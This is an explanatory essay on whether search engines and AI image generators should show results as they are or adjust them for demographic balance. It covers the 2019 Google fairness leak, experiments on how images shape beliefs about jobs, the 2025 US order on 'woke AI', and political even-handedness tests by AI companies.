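On 24 June 2019, Project Veritas released a video accusing Google of political bias. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Stoke Fears About Google’s Neutrality and Influence* describes Project Veritas as a controversial conservative group that critics often accuse of publishing false or misleading information. The video included hidden-camera footage of Jen Gennai, Google's head of responsible innovation, along with internal documents and an interview with an anonymous insider. That August, the insider identified himself as Zachary Vorhies, a Google software engineer. Vorhies said he found the documents by searching for keywords, and that any full-time employee could have done the same.

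One document defined "algorithmic unfairness" as "unjust or prejudicial treatment of people" related to characteristics such as race, income, sexual orientation or gender, The Washington Times (2019) reported. In a passage printed in TheBlaze's *Google exec discusses 'preventing the next Trump situation'* (2019), the document considered an image search for "CEOs" that shows mostly men. It classed such results as algorithmic unfairness even if they were a "factually accurate representation of the world", on the ground that they would "reinforce a stereotype" about women as leaders.

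Calling a page unfair didn't commit Google to changing it, however. The writers went on to say that accuracy could affect whether and how Google should respond. Where a system gives a true picture of the world as it is, they wrote, the right course might be to "take no action". In other cases, Google might consider how to "help society reach a more fair and equitable state", either by changing a product or through social programmes outside it.

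Hirschauer (2019), a conservative critic, thought the definition sounded benign until reading in the document that an accurate picture of the world could violate it. The objection has force even with the qualification, because "unfairness" suggests that the search engine has done something wrong, whereas if its results are accurate, any injustice lies in how companies choose their chief executives.

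Vorhies made the much more serious charge that by "fairness" Google meant manipulating search results to get "the political agenda that they want", according to PJ Media's *Project Veritas Reveals Google's 'Fairness' Efforts to Prevent 2016 From Happening Again* (2019). In filmed remarks that seemed to support him, Gennai said that Google was training its algorithms with the 2016 election in mind, and asked whether the outcome would be different if 2016 happened again.

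Gennai replied that Project Veritas had "selectively edited" her words, The Daily Beast reported, and that she had been describing work against foreign interference in elections. She admitted using "imprecise language" in a casual conversation at a restaurant. She also said she didn't work on any of the products she had discussed, according to the Washington Examiner. Taken literally, her remark about a different outcome goes beyond foreign interference. But if she didn't work on those products, she is a weak source for how they operated.

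Google's answers to Congress were incomplete. The day after the video came out, Senator Ted Cruz questioned Maggie Stanphill, who worked on digital wellbeing at Google, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, published as *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024). Cruz read from a leaked slide with a proposal to "intervene for fairness". Stanphill didn't know the document but said she disagreed with the sentiment. Cruz asked her to confirm in writing whether the leaked documents were accurate, and the published record contains no reply on that point.

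In July, Cruz asked Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, about the fairness passage. Cruz wanted to know when the policy began, who decided that fairness should come before accuracy, and whether Google told its users. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Questions for the Record for Karan Bhatia*, Google denied changing any product to promote a political ideology but didn't answer those questions. The denial doesn't rule out a change like the one in the CEO example, since an employee who added women to the page might not regard it as political. Google also said that neither "social desirability" nor "truth or falsity" was a factor in its search algorithms. The first claim is harder to reconcile with such a change.

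The documents show that some Google employees thought an accurate result could be unfair and that the company might act on it, but they don't identify any search results page that Google changed. The passages on CEOs aren't about candidates or parties, so they can't support the charge about elections. Big If True's *Project Veritas posts questionable document following its Google bias allegations* (2019) called the wider allegations unsubstantiated and questioned the authenticity of another document that Project Veritas posted that week.

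Data from August 2020, 14 months later, offer a partial check on what Google was doing. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected Google's top 100 images for thousands of jobs and social roles. For the 685 occupations they could match to official figures, the images averaged about 57.5% men, compared with 54% in the American workforce. If Google had been balancing all occupations, the images should have been less male than the workforce, though it could still have adjusted a few prominent searches. Google later openly pursued representational goals, such as a wider range of skin tones in Search and varied people in Gemini's images.

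### Whether pictures shape beliefs

The argument for balance has three steps:

1. Pictures influence what people believe about who does a job, or who could.
2. A skewed set of pictures therefore does harm, for example by making employers less willing to hire women.
3. A developer that can reduce this harm may do so by changing the mix.

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022), Vlasceanu and Amodio tested the link between pictures and beliefs. They first searched Google Images for "person" in the local language in 37 countries, and three months later in 52. Countries with more gender inequality tended to have more men in the results, with correlations of 0.47 and 0.50 in the two searches. About 90% of the people pictured were men in Hungary and Turkey, compared with about 30% in Belgium.

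The researchers then showed 130 Americans made-up pages of Google results for four obscure jobs: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. (A peruker makes wigs.) Each page had either nine men for every woman or equal numbers. Beforehand, participants guessed that a woman was the more likely worker less than 40% of the time. Afterwards, they guessed again, said who was more likely to be hired, and chose between a male and a female applicant from photographs. The last two columns below are calculated from the published test statistics:

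| Page shown | Thought a woman more likely to do the job | Thought a woman more likely to be hired | Chose the female applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% men | 31% | 27% | 39% |
| 50% men | 58% | 56% | 64% |

One page of pictures therefore shifted hiring choices by about 25 percentage points. Most of the change in belief came from the balanced page, because participants already assumed that the workers were men. In a follow-up with 128 people, those who saw a page with 70% women chose the female applicant about 33 points more often than those who saw one with 90% men, so pictures can evidently create a preference in either direction. Even after seeing the page with equal numbers of men and women, participants chose the woman 64% of the time rather than half the time.

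The effect is probably much smaller in ordinary life. Vlasceanu and Amodio deliberately chose unfamiliar jobs, so participants had little information besides the pictures. Participants also answered the same questions before and after seeing the page, and may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. For better-known jobs, a 2015 study by Kay and colleagues found that image results shifted people's estimates of the gender mix by about 7%, according to *Representativeness and face-ism*.

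Guilbeault and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment, in which 423 Americans each looked up 22 occupations. Some searched for images on Google, and others for written descriptions on Google News. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

The material people found differed far more than their beliefs did. The images were on average 0.42 more gendered than the written descriptions, but the image group's ratings were only 0.06 further from zero than those of the text group or the control group. The effect was larger for a few occupations, such as "model", which the text group rated −0.32 on average and the image group rated −0.62. The image group also scored higher than the control group on an implicit association test, both immediately and three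 days later. The researchers call the results on implicit bias only suggestive, and the image group's difference from the text group could be due to chance.

### From beliefs to harm

These experiments support the claim that pictures affect beliefs about who does a job. They provide less evidence about who people think could do it, because neither measured how participants judged women's ability. They also didn't examine real job applications or hiring decisions.

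A stronger association with one sex isn't always a mistake, either. If nine in ten wigmakers are men, people who see a page with that ratio learn something true. The experiments therefore support both sides, since the influence that makes a skewed page harmful would also make a balanced page misleading in this case.

People who want accurate search results and people who want balanced ones both have reason to correct results that exaggerate a gap between groups. Guilbeault and colleagues' comparison of Google's results with the workforce suggests that the results exaggerated men's share of many jobs. The two sides disagree about results that are already accurate. The argument that accurate results cause harm depends on people going from "most wigmakers are men" to "I should hire a man". Vlasceanu and Amodio estimated that about two-thirds of the effect of search results on hiring choices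 came through changed beliefs about who does the job. They didn't vary those beliefs separately, so the estimate assumes that nothing else links the beliefs to the choices.

Showing equal numbers of women and men can also leave other stereotypes in place. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* reports a study of 1.4 million online images in which women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles. A page showing 50 young women and 50 older men would be balanced by sex but still suggest that senior people are men.

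### The case against adjusting results

Critics of balance have strong reasons to say that developers should not alter accurate pictures, even if those pictures can do harm. A search is usually a request for information. A student who looks up "CEO" may want to know what the job is like, including that most chief executives are men. People campaigning for more women to get the job need that fact even more. A balanced page of results would hide the inequality that the developer hoped to reduce.

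Adjusting the page without saying so makes this worse. People can allow for the photographs in a university brochure because they know the photographs are meant to make a good impression, but not for changes to a page they take for a fair sample of the world. Google publishes the number of changes it makes to its search engine each year but not the nature of each one because, as it told the Senate Commerce Committee, spammers could exploit the details. That is a sensible reason for secrecy about spam filters, but the secrecy also keeps users from knowing whether the company has pursued a social aim.

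After Gemini's historical images caused a scandal in 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that people trusted the company's products because it had always tried to provide "helpful, accurate, and unbiased information" (Fortune, 2024). Someone who learns that Google altered the mix of chief executives it shows has some reason to wonder about its results on other subjects, such as crime or elections.

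Openness wouldn't resolve the objection that a private company has no standing to choose a social ideal for everyone. In the hidden-camera footage, Gennai said Google had published its AI principles because nobody else was defining what was fair: "we are a big company, we're going to say it". Voters didn't elect Google's managers and can't remove them. Vlasceanu and Amodio put Google's share of the world's searches at over 92%, so its idea of a fair society could influence a great many people.

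This worry extends beyond conservatives. Jon Tester, a Democratic senator, said that Google's executives could "literally sit down at a board meeting and determine the next president", according to Broadband Breakfast. People who agree with Google's current ideals also have reason for caution, because future managers, or a government pressuring them, could use the same power for other ends.

### Replies from the side of balance

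Defenders of balance answer that every ranking already involves choices. Google's search engine weighs how relevant, fresh and authoritative a page seems. In a crisis such as a mass shooting, it gives more weight to authority and less to freshness. The people who publish the pictures make choices too. Guilbeault and colleagues found that personal blogs were the most common source of Google's images, followed by business, news and stock-photo sites. An unadjusted page of image results for chief executives therefore reflects what these sites published, which may differ from the workforce.

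This reply shows that a developer can't guarantee accuracy by leaving the algorithm alone. But it doesn't make all choices equally acceptable. Putting recent articles first helps people find what they asked for, whereas adding women to an accurate page serves an aim they may not share.

A search engine could avoid misleading anyone by labelling adjusted pages or letting users switch the adjustment off. At the June 2019 hearing, senators discussed a similar switch for personalised results. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram doubted that it would work, because a company that profits from personal data would have a motive to make the unpersonalised version worse. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, expected most people to keep the version that saved them time. A switch for gender balance might likewise go unused, leaving most of the influence with whoever chose the default.

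Wolfram also proposed a remedy for the problem of standing. Outside firms could rank a platform's content or set constraints on the mix, and each user could choose a firm they trusted. For instance, one firm might guarantee equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning items, and another might promote some other kind of content. Google replied that people already had a choice of search engines, noting that DuckDuckGo had reached a billion searches a month. But switching to a smaller rival doesn't give users Google's index with a different ranking.

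Google would need less authority if it corrected its images only where they show a smaller share of women, or of men, than the occupation actually has. It would still have to choose a country and define the occupation, but it wouldn't have to decide how many chief executives ought to be women.

### A historical scene, a doctor and a statistic

Whether accuracy or balance has the stronger case depends on the request. A picture of the signing of the American Declaration of Independence should show white men, because all 56 signers were. The evidence that pictures shape beliefs counts against balance here, because a mixed group would suggest that women and Black Americans could take part in a government that excluded them. But accuracy doesn't always favour a uniform picture. Women and Black people lived in Philadelphia in 1776, so a picture showing only white men in its streets would also be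 wrong.

A request for "a doctor" is more open. Roughly four in ten practising doctors in the United States are women, but more than half of medical students are. A developer committed to accuracy must decide whether to depict the profession as it is or as it will soon be. In 100 pictures, the difference between 40 women and 50 is small compared with the error of a generator that nearly always draws a man. A single picture of one doctor can't reflect the proportion of women in the profession. The case for balance is strongest for requests like this, as long as users can get a male or female doctor by asking for one.

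A system asked what share of American chief executives are women should give the actual figure, which is 33% for 2025, rather than a balanced one. A search engine could also print that figure above a balanced page of pictures, so that users don't mistake the pictures for a representative sample. This might not work. In Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment, images strengthened people's associations but written descriptions didn't change them, so a line of text may do little to offset the effect of a page of photographs.

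### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump came down on the side of accuracy in an order of 23 July 2025, three months after his order against disparate-impact rules. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) applies to large language models that federal agencies buy, and leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else. It sets two conditions:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully. It must also give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
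- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies. It counts the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in a model's output as DEI, along with concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. It gives the example of a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope and the Founding Fathers, which matches what Gemini did. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes that the order also makes allowances for technical limits and national security systems.

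The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to issue guidance and agencies another 90 days to adopt procedures, according to Mondaq. The office published its guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. It told agencies to write both principles into their contracts for language models. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model, an acceptable use policy, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests, but should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

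Supporters can argue that the government is acting as a customer, and that any customer may ask for truthful software. The neutrality condition also addresses the complaint about hidden adjustments, because it allows judgements that users can readily see.

Critics object that the order itself isn't neutral, because DEI is the only ideology it names. There is research evidence both for and against the claim that unconscious bias affects behaviour. A truthful model has to be able to discuss that evidence, but a vendor afraid of losing a contract might make it avoid the subject. In August 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that the order would discourage companies from reducing bias and so make their models less accurate. Companies may also prefer to maintain one version of a model, in which case the government's conditions could affect everyone who uses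 it.

The order's focus on intention creates another gap. A developer that deliberately made its image generator draw equal numbers of male and female doctors might be accused of manipulating representation. If a generator drew only male doctors because of its training pictures, its developer would have encoded nothing on purpose, even though the pictures would be less accurate. The order works best for historical scenes, where facts determine who should appear.

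The guidance also sets no common test or passing score for neutrality, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Large developers already publish many of the required documents, so complying takes them little extra work, and the guidance may not change much.

### Measuring political even-handedness

AI companies have developed their own tests of political neutrality. OpenAI's October 2025 evaluation, which asked about the same topics with different political slants, scored each reply for five faults:

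- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- escalating the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies showed any sign of political bias.

Anthropic published a test in November 2025 that used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as requests for essays defending two rival parties' health policies. A model does well if it puts equal effort into both, acknowledges counterarguments and doesn't refuse one side more often. Anthropic rated its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 even-handed in 94% of pairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. The main judge was a Claude model, which might favour Claude's way of answering.

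Both tests compare viewpoints, whereas demographic fairness compares groups of people, and a model can meet either standard without meeting the other. For example, a chatbot could write equally good essays for Democrats and Republicans but make every chief executive in its stories a man. Even-handedness can also conflict with the order's requirement for truth. If the evidence strongly favours one side of a factual dispute, a model that makes both sides sound equally convincing would be even-handed but would mislead readers about the evidence.
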